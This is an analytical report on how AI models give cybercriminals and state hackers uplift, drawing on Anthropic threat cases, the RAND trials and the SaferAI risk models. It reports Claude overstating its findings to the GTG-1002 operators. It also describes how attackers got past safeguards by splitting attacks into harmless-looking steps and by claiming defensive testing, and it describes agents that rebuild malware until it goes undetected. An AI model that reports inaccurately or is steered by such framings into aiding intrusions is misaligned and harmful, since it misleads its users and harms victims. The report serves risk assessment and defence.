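To make money from a break-in, a criminal has to sell what they stole or collect a payment, then move the proceeds without losing them or getting caught. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studies how people in the criminal underground use AI, drawing on a collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts. It argues that administration, customer management and cashing out limit the growth of many criminal businesses more than coding does. Newcomers also rely on social contacts to learn the trade, and a model can't easily replace those.

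Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled people got little from AI coding tools because ready-made attack scripts already served them well. This finding is a serious objection to the claim that AI with a task horizon of a few hours transforms what novices can do, since we have to measure uplift against everything a novice could already use. The finding also seems to conflict with RAND's follow-up.

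Timing may explain the difference. The paper appeared in March 2026, only a month after Opus 4.6, and most of the posts in the collection are years older. RAND argues that agents have removed one of the main limits of ready-made scripts, a novice's wait for someone more skilled to write one. An agent can produce a script for a known weakness on demand. Forum discussions from late 2026 would better show whether beginners now prefer agents.

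The evidence conflicts more about refusals than about any other obstacle. In RAND's trial, half of the people with AI access had a request refused, and 40% of those, about a fifth of the whole AI group, needed at least three follow-ups. Che and colleagues found that models rarely refused when someone presented an attack as a series of harmless-looking steps. The attacker in the OALABS case got past most of the agents' safeguards easily. But Hughes and colleagues saw encouraging evidence that safeguards were having a real effect on criminals.

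These findings are compatible if refusals mainly stop people who give up quickly or can't break a task into innocent-looking parts. In RAND's trial, refusals may have hidden some of the uplift that a less restricted model would have provided. Anthropic has since added systems that block certain requests in real time on its most capable models, so getting past safeguards may now be harder than these studies suggest. A novice can avoid the problem altogether by using an open model, though it would be somewhat less capable.

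An invented example shows how the remaining obstacles limit the value of a longer horizon. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of doing the technical work, a 50% chance of avoiding capture until they can profit, and a 30% chance of turning access into money. If the three are independent, the chance of a profitable attack is 0.75%. A model that raises the first figure to 90% raises the total to 13.5%, an 18-fold increase. But even a perfect hacking model could only raise it to 15%. After that, the novice gains more from help with hiding and money than from any further increase in the cyber horizon. (Someone who only wants to cause damage can skip the last step.)

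### The bands below 40 hours

For horizons under an hour, the evidence broadly supports the claim that criminals with many short, repetitive jobs gain most. Hughes and colleagues found the most disruptive use of AI in bulk activities such as running fake accounts and writing messages for fraud. Those activities aren't hacking, though, so the support is indirect. The trials don't show whether models this weak also let some novices complete simple attacks.

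Novices should gain most in the 1–8 hour band, and RAND's follow-up is consistent with that. The studies described here include no published cyber horizon for Opus 4.6, but Lyptus measured GPT-5.3 Codex, which is about the same age. Its horizon was 10.5 hours at 50%, which corresponds to roughly two hours at 80%. If Opus 4.6 was similar, a model near the bottom of the band could complete exercises that almost every novice with a chatbot had failed. Together with the case of the 14 companies, which involved a real attacker, this makes it likely that a horizon of a few hours is enough for the technical part of an attack on a poorly defended target, if the model works as an agent.

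Neither RAND study properly tests this band. The trial's models were too weak for its results to refute the claim about novices, and the follow-up had no novice participants, so it can't confirm the claim. An assessor should treat the band as probable for undefended systems and unproven for organisations that monitor their networks. RAND argues that future tests need active defenders.

There is much less evidence on AI in the 8–40 hour band, which should mainly help professionals attack more victims. The closest evidence is from RAND's trial, where technical participants finished an estimated 1.4 times faster with chatbots, but this result was not statistically significant. None of these studies measured how many victims a professional could attack in a month.

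The campaign against 1,200 websites raises a problem for how the table separates these two bands. Its operator's skill is unknown, but the instructions were so short that a beginner could have written something similar. Once an agent can carry out a whole attack, the same person can run many copies of it, limited mainly by cost and access. The $5,000 bill is above the $1,000 ceiling for an OC1 amateur but well within OC2's $10,000. A novice with that much money might be able to attack many targets at the same horizon where they first become able to attack at all, before agents reach the 8–40 hour band.

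## Checking the higher bands against criminal and state operations

Evidence about the bands above 40 hours has to come from real operations, because researchers can't run randomised trials on spy agencies. Most of the detailed accounts come from Anthropic, which sees only what attackers do with its own Claude models and chooses which cases to publish. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the company's September 2026 report gave no overall figures for misuse. The cases are therefore evidence of what attackers have done with AI, but not of how often they do it.

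### One extortionist, 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations in one month. Anthropic calls this operator GTG-2002 (GTG, for "generative threat group", is its label for attackers it has caught misusing AI). The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The operator stole their data and threatened to publish it, rather than locking their systems as ransomware gangs do.

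Claude worked on every stage of the campaign. It scanned thousands of remote-access points to find vulnerable ones, collected login details, helped the operator move through networks, and disguised tools to evade antivirus software. It then sorted the stolen records, used the victims' financial data to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid.

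It also doesn't estimate how long an expert would have needed, but the number of victims gives some idea. A person working 160 hours in the month would have had 9.4 hours for each of the 17 victims, to do everything from finding a way in to writing the demand. If each attack took an expert 51 hours, as in the invented six-step extortion example, all 17 would take 867 hours, or a month's work for more than five people. These numbers make Anthropic's claim that one operator had the impact of an entire criminal team plausible, although attacking a badly protected victim might take much less than 51 hours.

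The operator seems to have lacked labour more than skill. They gave Claude a file of preferred methods for each stage, which a complete beginner couldn't have written unaided. Anthropic describes such attacks as harder and slower for an individual to carry out by hand, not as impossible. But Claude also made decisions that call for judgement, such as how to get into a network and which data to steal, so it may have supplied some expertise as well as labour.

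This campaign came before Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which AISI later measured an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The horizons of earlier Claude models were probably no longer than that. So a model in the lowest band, under an hour, apparently enabled one person to attack at the rate of a small gang.

### Criminal groups in 2026

The best-documented criminal case of 2026 involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data in bulk and demanding money not to release it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one affiliate automatically searched 1.8 million mobile apps for credentials that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. This affiliate also copied login sessions covering more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the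 work. In a third intrusion, the attackers went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

These are elapsed times, so they aren't task horizons. They aren't clear proof of superhuman speed either, since the human analyst in Wiz and Irregular's comparison took over a system in about five minutes. But a human without AI can't repeat this against many victims at once, and Anthropic reports that individual operators handled dozens in parallel.

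People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned the stolen data into money. They often left the technical details to the model and may not have understood the systems they were stealing from. The model thus supplies expertise as well as labour to a criminal who knows extortion well but has never seen a particular company's software. Still, the collective was already known for large thefts, so the main change seems to be how many victims each affiliate can manage.

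A Russian-speaking criminal group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 shows the benefit of scale and a possible limit to it. After finding one method that worked against an AI company, the group tried similar methods on about thirty others in roughly four days. Its real aim was access to an unreleased Claude model, but it tried more than a dozen routes and all of them failed. Attacking more companies evidently didn't make up for whatever the group lacked to reach the model, though one failure doesn't prove that well-defended targets are out of reach.

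Several of these attackers also avoided paying for AI by stealing access keys from their victims and running attacks through the victims' accounts, in one case for about three weeks. At least until someone notices the charges, a budget ceiling such as OC2's $10,000 is therefore a poor guide to how much computing an attacker can use.

The clearest sign of a new ability comes from a lone hacktivist, GTG-50029, who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026 and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. In one session, Claude helped develop and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in website software, and the attack worked against at least four sites. The hacktivist also built a search engine for tens of millions of stolen personal records. Both tasks would normally require specialist skills. However, we don't know what this person could already do without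 AI, and an experienced programmer might mostly have saved time.

Anthropic concludes from such cases that intent now distinguishes criminals from states better than sophistication does. Its data on banned accounts gives this some support. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of their risk score, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. But any errors in Claude's grading of skill would weaken the correlation, and the score leaves out most of what distinguishes states, such as spies, legal powers and years of accumulated access.

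### GTG-1002 and the share of work done by AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group, GTG-1002, attacked about 30 organisations and succeeded against a handful. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. If a handful means three to five, the success rate was about 10% to 17%.

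The group had built a framework that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless alone, and the operators told Claude that it was doing defensive testing. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. For two parts of the operation, it gives typical times:

| Part of the operation | Claude's running time | Operator's time |
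| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a weakness, exploiting it and exploring the system | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting the contents of a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

Claude therefore ran for roughly 20 to 30 minutes for each minute of the operator's attention. This ratio doesn't measure how long an expert would have taken to do the same work, and Anthropic doesn't estimate that time.

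The operators spent their time choosing targets, approving the move from scouting to attacking, authorising the use of stolen credentials and deciding which data to take. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic estimates that each campaign involved perhaps four to six critical decisions. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings. It sometimes reported obtaining credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery.

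If AI saved 80% to 90% of the hours, each person could run 5 to 10 times as many operations. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimates that the work would have taken a team of about ten. The two figures agree, but both come from Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm each other. Anthropic inferred the 80% to 90% from the volume and pattern of requests, and a model can make thousands of requests that a human expert wouldn't have needed.

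The share also leaves out the work of building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the whole system. Suppose that an attack takes 60 expert hours by hand and 9 with the framework, a saving of 85%. If the framework took 1,500 hours to build, the group would need to attack about 30 targets to save that much time, which is roughly the number GTG-1002 attacked. The group may therefore have saved little time overall in its first campaign, but much more in any later one. Newcomers can now skip most of this work, since Anthropic found in 2026 that free attack frameworks reproduce much of the same machinery.

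Outside experts doubted several parts of the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces for defenders to look for, and that the methods were all off-the-shelf and detectable by existing products. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to step in. In an article archived by the AI Incident Database, other researchers compared AI to decades-old hacking tools that were useful but didn't make attackers much more capable.

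Easterly's objection applies most strongly to the 80% to 90% figure, which nobody can check without the logs. Beaumont's point about off-the-shelf methods is weaker, because an attacker limited by labour doesn't need new methods. Anthropic says the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and Guru and colleagues counted 30 attack techniques, while dozens of medium-risk attackers had used at least that many. GTG-1002 probably gained scale, but how much remains uncertain.

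The operators' availability probably limited that scale. According to Klein, the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday, although software can run continuously.

The campaign is also weaker evidence about OC4 than its state sponsor might suggest, because a team of about ten is the size of an OC3 operation. GTG-1002 looks like a state group running one of its cheaper operations.

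### Later state and state-like operations

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would more likely build its own system than use a closely watched American one, and suggested that the attackers had wanted Washington to notice them. But between December 2025 and August 2026, after GTG-1002 had become public, Anthropic caught a Russian-speaking group using Claude in much the same way. Martin reports that Anthropic matched this group, GTG-20006, to Midnight Blizzard, which Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. At least some state hackers evidently think that a commercial model is worth the risk of exposure, so GTG-1002 may not have been trying to get noticed.

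GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. It took emails from at least eight organisations and spent several days analysing a stolen drone vision system. AI handled much of the routine work, from preparing the infrastructure to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A person made each targeting decision and adjusted the automated instructions when necessary.

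The most unusual part was an automated cycle in which AI agents monitored whether security products could detect the group's malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Skilled developers have always done this, but each round used to take time, so a defender could set them back by publishing a new way to detect their tool. Anthropic argues that a group like this could now, at least in theory, recover faster than defenders can respond.

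This seems to conflict with Irregular's finding that even GPT-6 Astra succeeds only about half the time at avoiding detection. Feedback may explain the difference. A developer can test a disguised program against a security product and learn at once whether it passed, so a model can keep trying. An intruder in a live network gets no such feedback from a human security team, and may not notice a mistake until the team has already removed them.

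A third group, GTG-10007, is harder to classify. Its Chinese-speaking operators probably live in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates. Their material on foreign militaries matched the interests of state intelligence, but Anthropic doesn't say that they worked for the state. They targeted about fifty organisations and ran separate lines of work at once, some of which continued while they were away. One operator had interned at a security company, so they weren't novices, but their vulnerability research and espionage were what one would expect from a larger and more experienced team.

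### The NCSC's forecast after 2026

In May 2025, before any of these cases became public, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* set out what the UK's cyber agency expected. Its period runs into 2027, but most of its main judgements about attackers can already be compared with events:

| NCSC judgement | How it stands after 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are unlikely by 2027 | Holds for the published operations, in which people still chose targets and reviewed results |
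| Skilled people will have to stay involved | Weaker: people stayed involved, but some had little skill |
| AI will improve existing methods and not create new kinds of attack | Holds: Anthropic found familiar methods, carried out faster and more cheaply |
| Skilled attackers will automate evasion and work at a larger scale | Holds: GTG-20006 did both |
| In the near term, only highly capable states will use AI's full potential in advanced operations | Doubtful: students and a lone hacktivist got further than this suggests |
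| Novices will gain from a low base, in opportunistic information gathering and disruption | Too modest: the low-skilled attacker in the OALABS case used agents to breach 14 companies |

The first judgement may hold because attackers have limited access to the strongest models, a reason the NCSC didn't give. Both Astra models can now get through AISI's hardened range without human help, so the technical part of a fully automated attack no longer seems out of reach on unmonitored networks. But Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and attackers have had little chance to use them without safeguards. The absence of fully automated attacks therefore partly reflects limited access. The forecast will face a much harder test if an open model reaches the same level.

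The second judgement has held up least well because it equates human involvement with skill. In the published cases, people mainly decided whom to attack and what to do with the results. Those decisions require knowledge of the victim or the market, but not necessarily of hacking. Building GTG-1002's framework still took skill, and directing GTG-20006's longer campaign probably did too.

The NCSC has since moved its forecast horizon to 2028. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary of the review the agency published in November 2026, reports that the NCSC expects someone to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure by 2028. The summary also reports that most successful attacks still rely on known weaknesses, poor passwords and deceiving people.

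### What longer horizons may not give a state

A leading intelligence service may not be constrained mainly by hacking labour, because it often already has suitable tools or access that its staff gained years earlier. A model that could do 800 hours of development would be of little use in an operation that needs only an afternoon of work to adapt an existing tool.

Decisions also take time. In GTG-1002's campaign the operators approved each stage within minutes, but an agency planning something riskier might need approval from lawyers, diplomats or ministers. Suppose an operation involves 40 working days of technical work and six decisions that take two days each. If AI makes the technical work ten times faster, cutting it to 4 days, the whole operation shrinks from 52 days to 16, which is only about three times faster. The agency could run more operations side by side, but only if the people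 who approve them can keep up.

For sabotage, the limit may be how many operations a government wants. A government that would disrupt a rival's power supply only in a war won't do it more often just because the hacking takes less work. In routine spying, by contrast, agencies tend to have more targets than staff, and a general approval might cover many operations. Extra labour therefore probably helps more with a state's many OC4 operations than with its few at OC5.

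Secrecy limits which model a state can use. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 because they sent their work through its service. An agency would probably want to run the model for its most sensitive operations on its own machines. Unless the state can build something better, it would have to use an open model, with a shorter horizon than the best closed ones. A model can also help an officer study a potential human source, but it can't easily win that person's trust or carry equipment into a building.

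Public evidence is therefore least informative about the top of the scale. An agency that uses AI as Saade expected, on private systems and with its best people, won't appear in Anthropic's reports. The published cases give us good reasons to expect that OC5 operations face obstacles other than a shortage of skilled hours, but they don't show that these operations gain little from AI.

### Vulnerability research as scarce labour

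The strongest argument that states would gain a lot from AI is that it could help them find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities, often called zero-days. The software's maker has no fix for these flaws, so even a well-run organisation may be exposed. Finding one and turning it into a working attack takes rare expertise and often a long time. According to Anthropic, the supply of working attacks and skilled operators has historically been the main constraint on cyber operations. The NCSC expected AI's most significant effect on cyber threats to come from research into vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

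By late 2026, AI had found vulnerabilities in large numbers:

| Who used AI to search | What it found | How firm the number is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-10007, in network appliances | More than a dozen zero-days in one month | Anthropic calls them possible findings |
| GTG-10007, in a major security product | Several previously unknown vulnerabilities | The operators confirmed them in their own lab |
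| Anthropic, with Claude Mythos Preview | Thousands of serious vulnerabilities | Confirmed share not stated |
| UK government, in a pilot called Project DROMOS | Hundreds of issues in government code | The NCSC calls them potential |

The Mythos Preview figure comes from NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, and the DROMOS figure comes from techUK. The numbers aren't comparable, because a potential issue in government code may be a minor fault, while a working attack on a security product is valuable to a spy. None of the figures includes a measurement of the human time saved.

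We can only estimate that saving. Suppose that 12 of GTG-10007's possible findings were new, that half of those were real, and that each real one would have taken an expert 200 hours. The workflow would then have replaced 1,200 hours of expert work in a month, or the work of seven and a half people. If only two were real and each would have taken 50 hours, it would have replaced less than one person. These durations are invented, but the range shows why a count of findings is little help in estimating labour unless someone also records how many are real and how long experts take to find similar ones.

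Vulnerability research suits AI even when the model's horizon is short. GTG-10007's agents examined a product, guessed where it might be weak, wrote an attack, tried it on a copy and revised it until it worked. They could repeat this around the clock without alerting a victim, and a failed guess used only computing time. Automatic testing also reduces the problem of invented results that GTG-1002 encountered. A project that would take a person weeks can then consist mostly of short attempts, so a model may be able to complete it without a horizon of weeks.

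The number of vulnerabilities an attacker can use depends on how many it finds and how long each stays secret before defenders fix it. If a state finds 10 a year and each stays secret for two years, it will have about 20 to use at any time. If AI triples its discoveries to 30 a year, the stock rises to about 60. But if defenders use AI to find the same flaws and halve the time each stays secret, the stock rises only to about 30. No published figures give the discovery rate or the period of secrecy for 2026.

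Most attackers also have easier ways in. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through public-facing applications, phishing, misused accounts or remote services. Some attacks on applications may involve unknown flaws, but using a stolen password is usually easier. New vulnerabilities matter most against targets that have closed the familiar routes, and leading states are most likely to spend months on those same targets. AI could therefore help an OC4 agency considerably, even if the agency already has plenty of ordinary hackers.

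### The bands above 40 hours

Small criminal groups were expected to become able to do long specialist jobs, such as building a custom tool, once models reached the 40–160 hour band. In 2026, the hacktivist and the Changsha group both did work of that kind with Claude models that no evaluator has placed in the band. Part of the predicted gain probably arrives before models reach the band, because a person who can divide a 100-hour project into pieces and tell whether each piece works doesn't need a model that can do the whole project alone.

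The other half of the prediction was that such groups could start attacking better-defended victims. The evidence on this half is limited, but it supports the boundary better. GTG-50020 could attack thirty AI companies in four days but never reached the unreleased model it wanted. If small groups using models in this band still fail against targets like that, the claim about the band is wrong.

The claim about scale in the top band needs a larger correction. GTG-1002 used a model that probably had an 80% horizon of well under an hour, and still saved a state group considerable labour. Skilled organisations start to gain scale in the lowest band, once they have built a framework that divides up the work, and longer horizons reduce how much dividing and checking they have to do. The 160-hour boundary therefore can't mark the start of that gain, and should apply only to single jobs that are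 hard to divide, such as developing a tool that must work unnoticed for months inside a system the developers can't copy and test.

There is almost no evidence for those jobs. The tasks in existing cyber suites are too short to test them, and none of the published operations involved a model with a measured horizon above 40 hours. Assessors can be fairly confident that AI already gives criminal groups and some state groups more operations per person. They can still only guess whether a model with a 200-hour horizon would let a syndicate do what now takes a state's experts. Vulnerability research is the first place to look for an answer, because assessors can count the confirmed findings per expert.

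## Deciding whether weak or strong attackers matter more

The bands predict which attackers a model will help, but not how much harm that help will do. Evaluators can't test every model thoroughly in every band, so they need to know where added capability does the most damage. They should focus on the 1–8 hour band if most of the extra harm would come from novices, and put more work into the bands above 40 hours if it would come from syndicates and states, even though there is much less evidence for those bands.

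### Adding up yearly harm

The expected harm from cyberattacks in a year is a sum over the tiers of attacker:

H = Σ Nᵢ × aᵢ × pᵢ × dᵢ

For each tier i, N is the number of attackers, a is the number of attempts each makes per year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d is the average damage per success. The harm a model adds is H with the model minus H without it.

The table works through three cases. All the figures are invented.

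| Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Yearly harm | Added by AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 amateurs | 2 | 1%, rising to 3% | $50,000 | $10 million, rising to $30 million | $20 million |
| 10 elite groups | 20, rising to 40 | 50% | $5 million | $500 million, rising to $1 billion | $500 million |
| 100,000 amateurs | 2 | 1%, rising to 5% | $200,000 | $400 million, rising to $2 billion | $1.6 billion |

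In the first case AI triples the harm that amateurs do, while in the second it doubles the harm that elite groups do. The increase from elite groups is still 25 times as large, because they were doing far more damage to begin with. A finding that AI helps amateurs more in percentage terms therefore doesn't show which tier matters more.

In the third case, the ranking reverses and amateurs add more harm than the elite groups. They add 80 times as much harm as in the first case because there are ten times as many of them, their success rate rises by four percentage points instead of two, and each success does four times the damage. The harm amateurs add must grow more than 25-fold to overtake that of the elite groups, so no single change would be enough. A larger pool and higher damage would together be enough, since they multiply the added harm by 40, but a larger pool and the bigger rise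 in success would multiply it by only 20.

Extra skill also helps weak attackers most, while extra labour helps strong ones most. An elite group that already succeeds half the time can at most double its success rate, whereas an unaided amateur's could in principle rise a hundredfold. But each extra elite operation does an expected $2.5 million of damage. An extra attempt by the amateur in the first case does an expected $500, so it would take 5,000 of those attempts to match one elite operation.

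Attackers in the middle can gain from both more attempts and a higher success rate. Suppose 200 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, succeed 10% of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success, for a total of $500 million a year. If AI raises both their attempts and their success rate by half, the two increases multiply, so the harm rises 2.25-fold. That adds $625 million a year, more than the elite groups add.

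### The case for each tier

In the report on its randomised trial, RAND recommends that AI companies avoid enabling new would-be attackers while continuing to develop advanced cyber capabilities. The best argument for this priority is that new attackers caused no harm before, so any harm they cause is additional. Police and security firms can follow a few dozen known gangs but would struggle to follow 100,000 individuals. Some newcomers might also have motives that are rare among skilled attackers today. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) suggests that terrorists may have carried out few cyberattacks because they lack access to expertise, which AI could supply.

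RAND's trial tested only people below expert level, so it can't establish that novices matter more than states. Not every newly capable person would become an attacker, either. At a ransomware workshop held by Murray and colleagues, some experts argued that the hardest barrier to joining a gang's network of affiliates isn't technical. One gang, LockBit, asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts thought that newcomers could work alone, using old ransomware code that anyone can download, but they would need a name that victims recognise as a credible threat.

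Irregular's *Frontier AI is empowering the least capable cyber actors* also finds the clearest gains among the least capable attackers, and says the implications for top-tier hackers are less clear. The effect on top-tier hackers could still be large, and even a small effect at that level could do a lot of damage.

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the main case that mid-tier attackers gain most from AI. Published after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, it argues that these attackers know enough to check a model's output but used to lack the resources to work quickly and at scale. It relies on an assessment by the security company CrowdStrike, whose examples are North Korea and the criminal group Akira, which has hit more than 250 organisations.

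CSIS thinks leading states mostly use AI to refine what they could already do. APT28, a Russian group, built AI into a malware program, but CrowdStrike judged that this did not make the program meaningfully more effective or sophisticated. Beginners often can't recognise a model's mistakes. For as little as $300, criminals can subscribe to an AI tool that writes malicious code, but its output often contains serious errors. Two ransomware programs had the same encryption flaws, which came from templates that one AI tool had generated.

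The argument about beginners is weaker now that agents can correct many of their own mistakes, as the OALABS case suggests. CSIS's argument about skilled people with few resources has held up better. CSIS cites one capable operator who directed every stage of an operation that used Claude Code and ChatGPT to breach nine Mexican government agencies.

Even if CSIS is right that mid-level attackers gain the most from AI, they may not do the most harm, since harm also depends on how many such groups there are and whom they attack. CSIS's category also includes both Akira, which resembles an OC3 syndicate, and some North Korean operations that are probably at OC4. It therefore covers several horizon bands, which makes it too broad to show which one to watch.

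A third view is that AI mainly helps already skilled people do more. The company Beeble argues on its blog that the real risk is a skilled attacker who uses AI to explore a network faster after breaking in. The post is weak evidence, but the cases of single criminals and small state teams attacking dozens of organisations at once also support this view. Cybercrime also seems to be highly concentrated. One expert in Murray and colleagues' workshop said the top eight sellers of access to hacked companies account for 80% of all listings. If ransomware is similar, helping the many weaker attackers would raise the average attacker's ability without changing the total much.

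This view also gets stronger as AI improves. Once a model can do all the technical work of a simple attack, a better model adds little for a novice, who still has to avoid getting caught and turn access into money. Skilled groups can still use the better model on harder targets and longer jobs. The tier that gained most from the models of 2025 may therefore not gain most from the next model.

The usual reply is that skilled groups can't expand forever. They need victims worth attacking and negotiators to deal with those victims. Several experts at the workshop also expected more attacks to bring more attention from the police. These limits probably matter less to spies than to extortionists.

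### Restraint and deterrence

The formula should count only attackers who are both able and willing to attack. For the most destructive operations, the ablest attackers may be the least willing. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers attacks that would cause $100 billion in damage. It concludes that top-tier states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but that the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them outside active conflict. It is therefore unclear how making such an attack easier for them would affect the risk.

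This is a good reason not to count every increase in a state's capability as added harm, and to worry more about such capabilities spreading to less cautious attackers. But GovAI argues that an AI system that let low-skilled people cause $100 billion of damage to the grid would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. Attacks causing $10 billion of damage look much easier, so weaker attackers could plausibly reach that level first.

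AI could also weaken states' restraint. Lohn points out that leaders have found cyberattacks too uncertain to rely on for important objectives, and AI could reduce that uncertainty by making more attempts possible. If each of five independent operations has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. More attempts also create more opportunities for an accident that escalates a conflict. If AI helps defenders find flaws sooner, a state may feel pressure to use a secret flaw before defenders discover it, unless AI makes new flaws so plentiful that losing one hardly matters.

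Deterrence requires victims to know who attacked them. CSIS expects AI to make this harder, because machine-written code and messages hide the habits and language errors that investigators look for. Lohn agrees this could happen but notes that AI may also find connections that people miss, and that money trails and motives would remain. It isn't clear whether AI will weaken deterrence much.

None of this applies well to spying, which states do constantly and with far less fear of retaliation. The formula may also undervalue spying because it counts damage in dollars. Stolen missile designs might do the victim little harm this year but a great deal in a war. An assessor who ranks tiers only by yearly economic loss will tend to underrate the strongest ones.

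### Rare but very large losses

An average damage figure can hide the possibility of a disaster. The clearest example is a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another without anyone directing it. If a model raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion worm from 1% to 3%, it adds $200 million to expected yearly harm, ten times what the 10,000 amateurs added. Yet even at 3% a year, there is a 74% chance of going ten years without such a worm, so an assessor could learn very little from a quiet decade about whether the risk had tripled.

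GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates this risk from historical cases, a model of attackers' capability, willingness and damage, and a pilot survey of security experts and successful forecasters. It estimates that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), worms that damage data would plausibly cause billions of dollars of additional harm a year. The median survey respondent thought the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 would roughly triple if this ability were widely available. The median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold under the same condition, to tens of billions of dollars.

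The survey was modest and dates from 2025, before Claude Mythos, and respondents had few past disasters on which to base their numbers. Still, the scenario matters for the ranking because it would give a strong attacker's tools to a larger and perhaps less cautious group of people. It also supports paying attention to the middle tiers, but for a different reason from CSIS's, which expects mid-tier groups to do more of what they already do. GovAI worries that one of them could do something it never could before.

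### Defenders who use the same models

AI can also lower an attacker's chance of success, possibly by different amounts for different tiers. In the example of the 100,000 amateurs, AI raised the success rate from 1% to 5%. If better defences held the rate to 2%, the added harm would fall from $1.6 billion to $400 million, and the elite groups' $500 million would again be larger.

Routine defence probably helps most against weak attackers, who tend to rely on known flaws and careless settings. Lohn expects AI to help small organisations most with routine defence, because large ones already employ skilled security teams. One US government guide to securing information systems is almost 500 pages long. Many of its tasks aren't difficult, but there are too many for a small company to manage, and a model could do much of this work.

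Defenders may not be quick enough, though. Lohn notes that organisations usually take much longer to install a fix than its developers take to write it, because an update can interrupt a service or break other software. According to CSIS, attackers now start looking for vulnerable systems within minutes of a new flaw being announced. AI that writes fixes faster won't close this gap unless it also helps organisations test and install them. A novice with an agent could attack many of the companies that haven't yet updated.

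Against stronger attackers, the balance between attack and defence depends more on who finds new flaws first. Lohn argues that if AI tools for finding flaws became widespread, defenders could struggle and the gap between the strongest and weakest attackers would narrow. But defenders have an advantage inside their own networks because they can give a model as much computing power and information as they like, while an intruder has to limit both to avoid notice. This should help most at organisations that can afford to monitor their networks.

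Lohn reviewed nine arguments that favour attackers and nine that favour defenders, along with 48 claims about the nature of cyber conflict, and found no single answer to which side AI will help. That seems right for cyberspace as a whole. An assessor can still ask which victims will adopt AI defences, and reduce the estimated harm only for attackers who target those victims.

### What SaferAI's models found

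In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published nine risk models, the most detailed attempt to put numbers into a formula like this one, in a project led by the AI safety organisation SaferAI. For each model, they first estimated yearly harm if attackers got no real help from AI.

Their worked example covers ransomware gangs that attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. It assumes ten gangs that each attack 200 companies a year and succeed 6.4% of the time. That success rate is the product of the chances of nine separate steps, none of them below 50%. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, of which $650,000 is the cost of recovery. The remaining $165,000 is the average ransom, on the assumption that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The yearly harm is then

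10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

They checked these figures by calculating how much each gang would collect in ransoms. The result was about $2.1 million a year, or $210,000 per member before costs, which they considered plausible.

The researchers then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve certain benchmark tasks. The tasks came from CyBench and from BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software. Nine human experts made these estimates for the ransomware example. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

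With the best AI of autumn 2025, expected harm changed as follows:

| Level | Attack | Change in expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | Phishing to redirect invoice payments | Rose, by the largest multiple of the nine |
| OC2 | Data theft with purchased passwords | Rose |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Rose |
| OC3 | Overloading a company's online services | Rose |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small companies | Rose |
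| OC3 | Ransomware against large companies | Fell |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a smaller electricity company | Rose |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large electricity company | Rose |
| OC5 | Theft of defence secrets | Fell |

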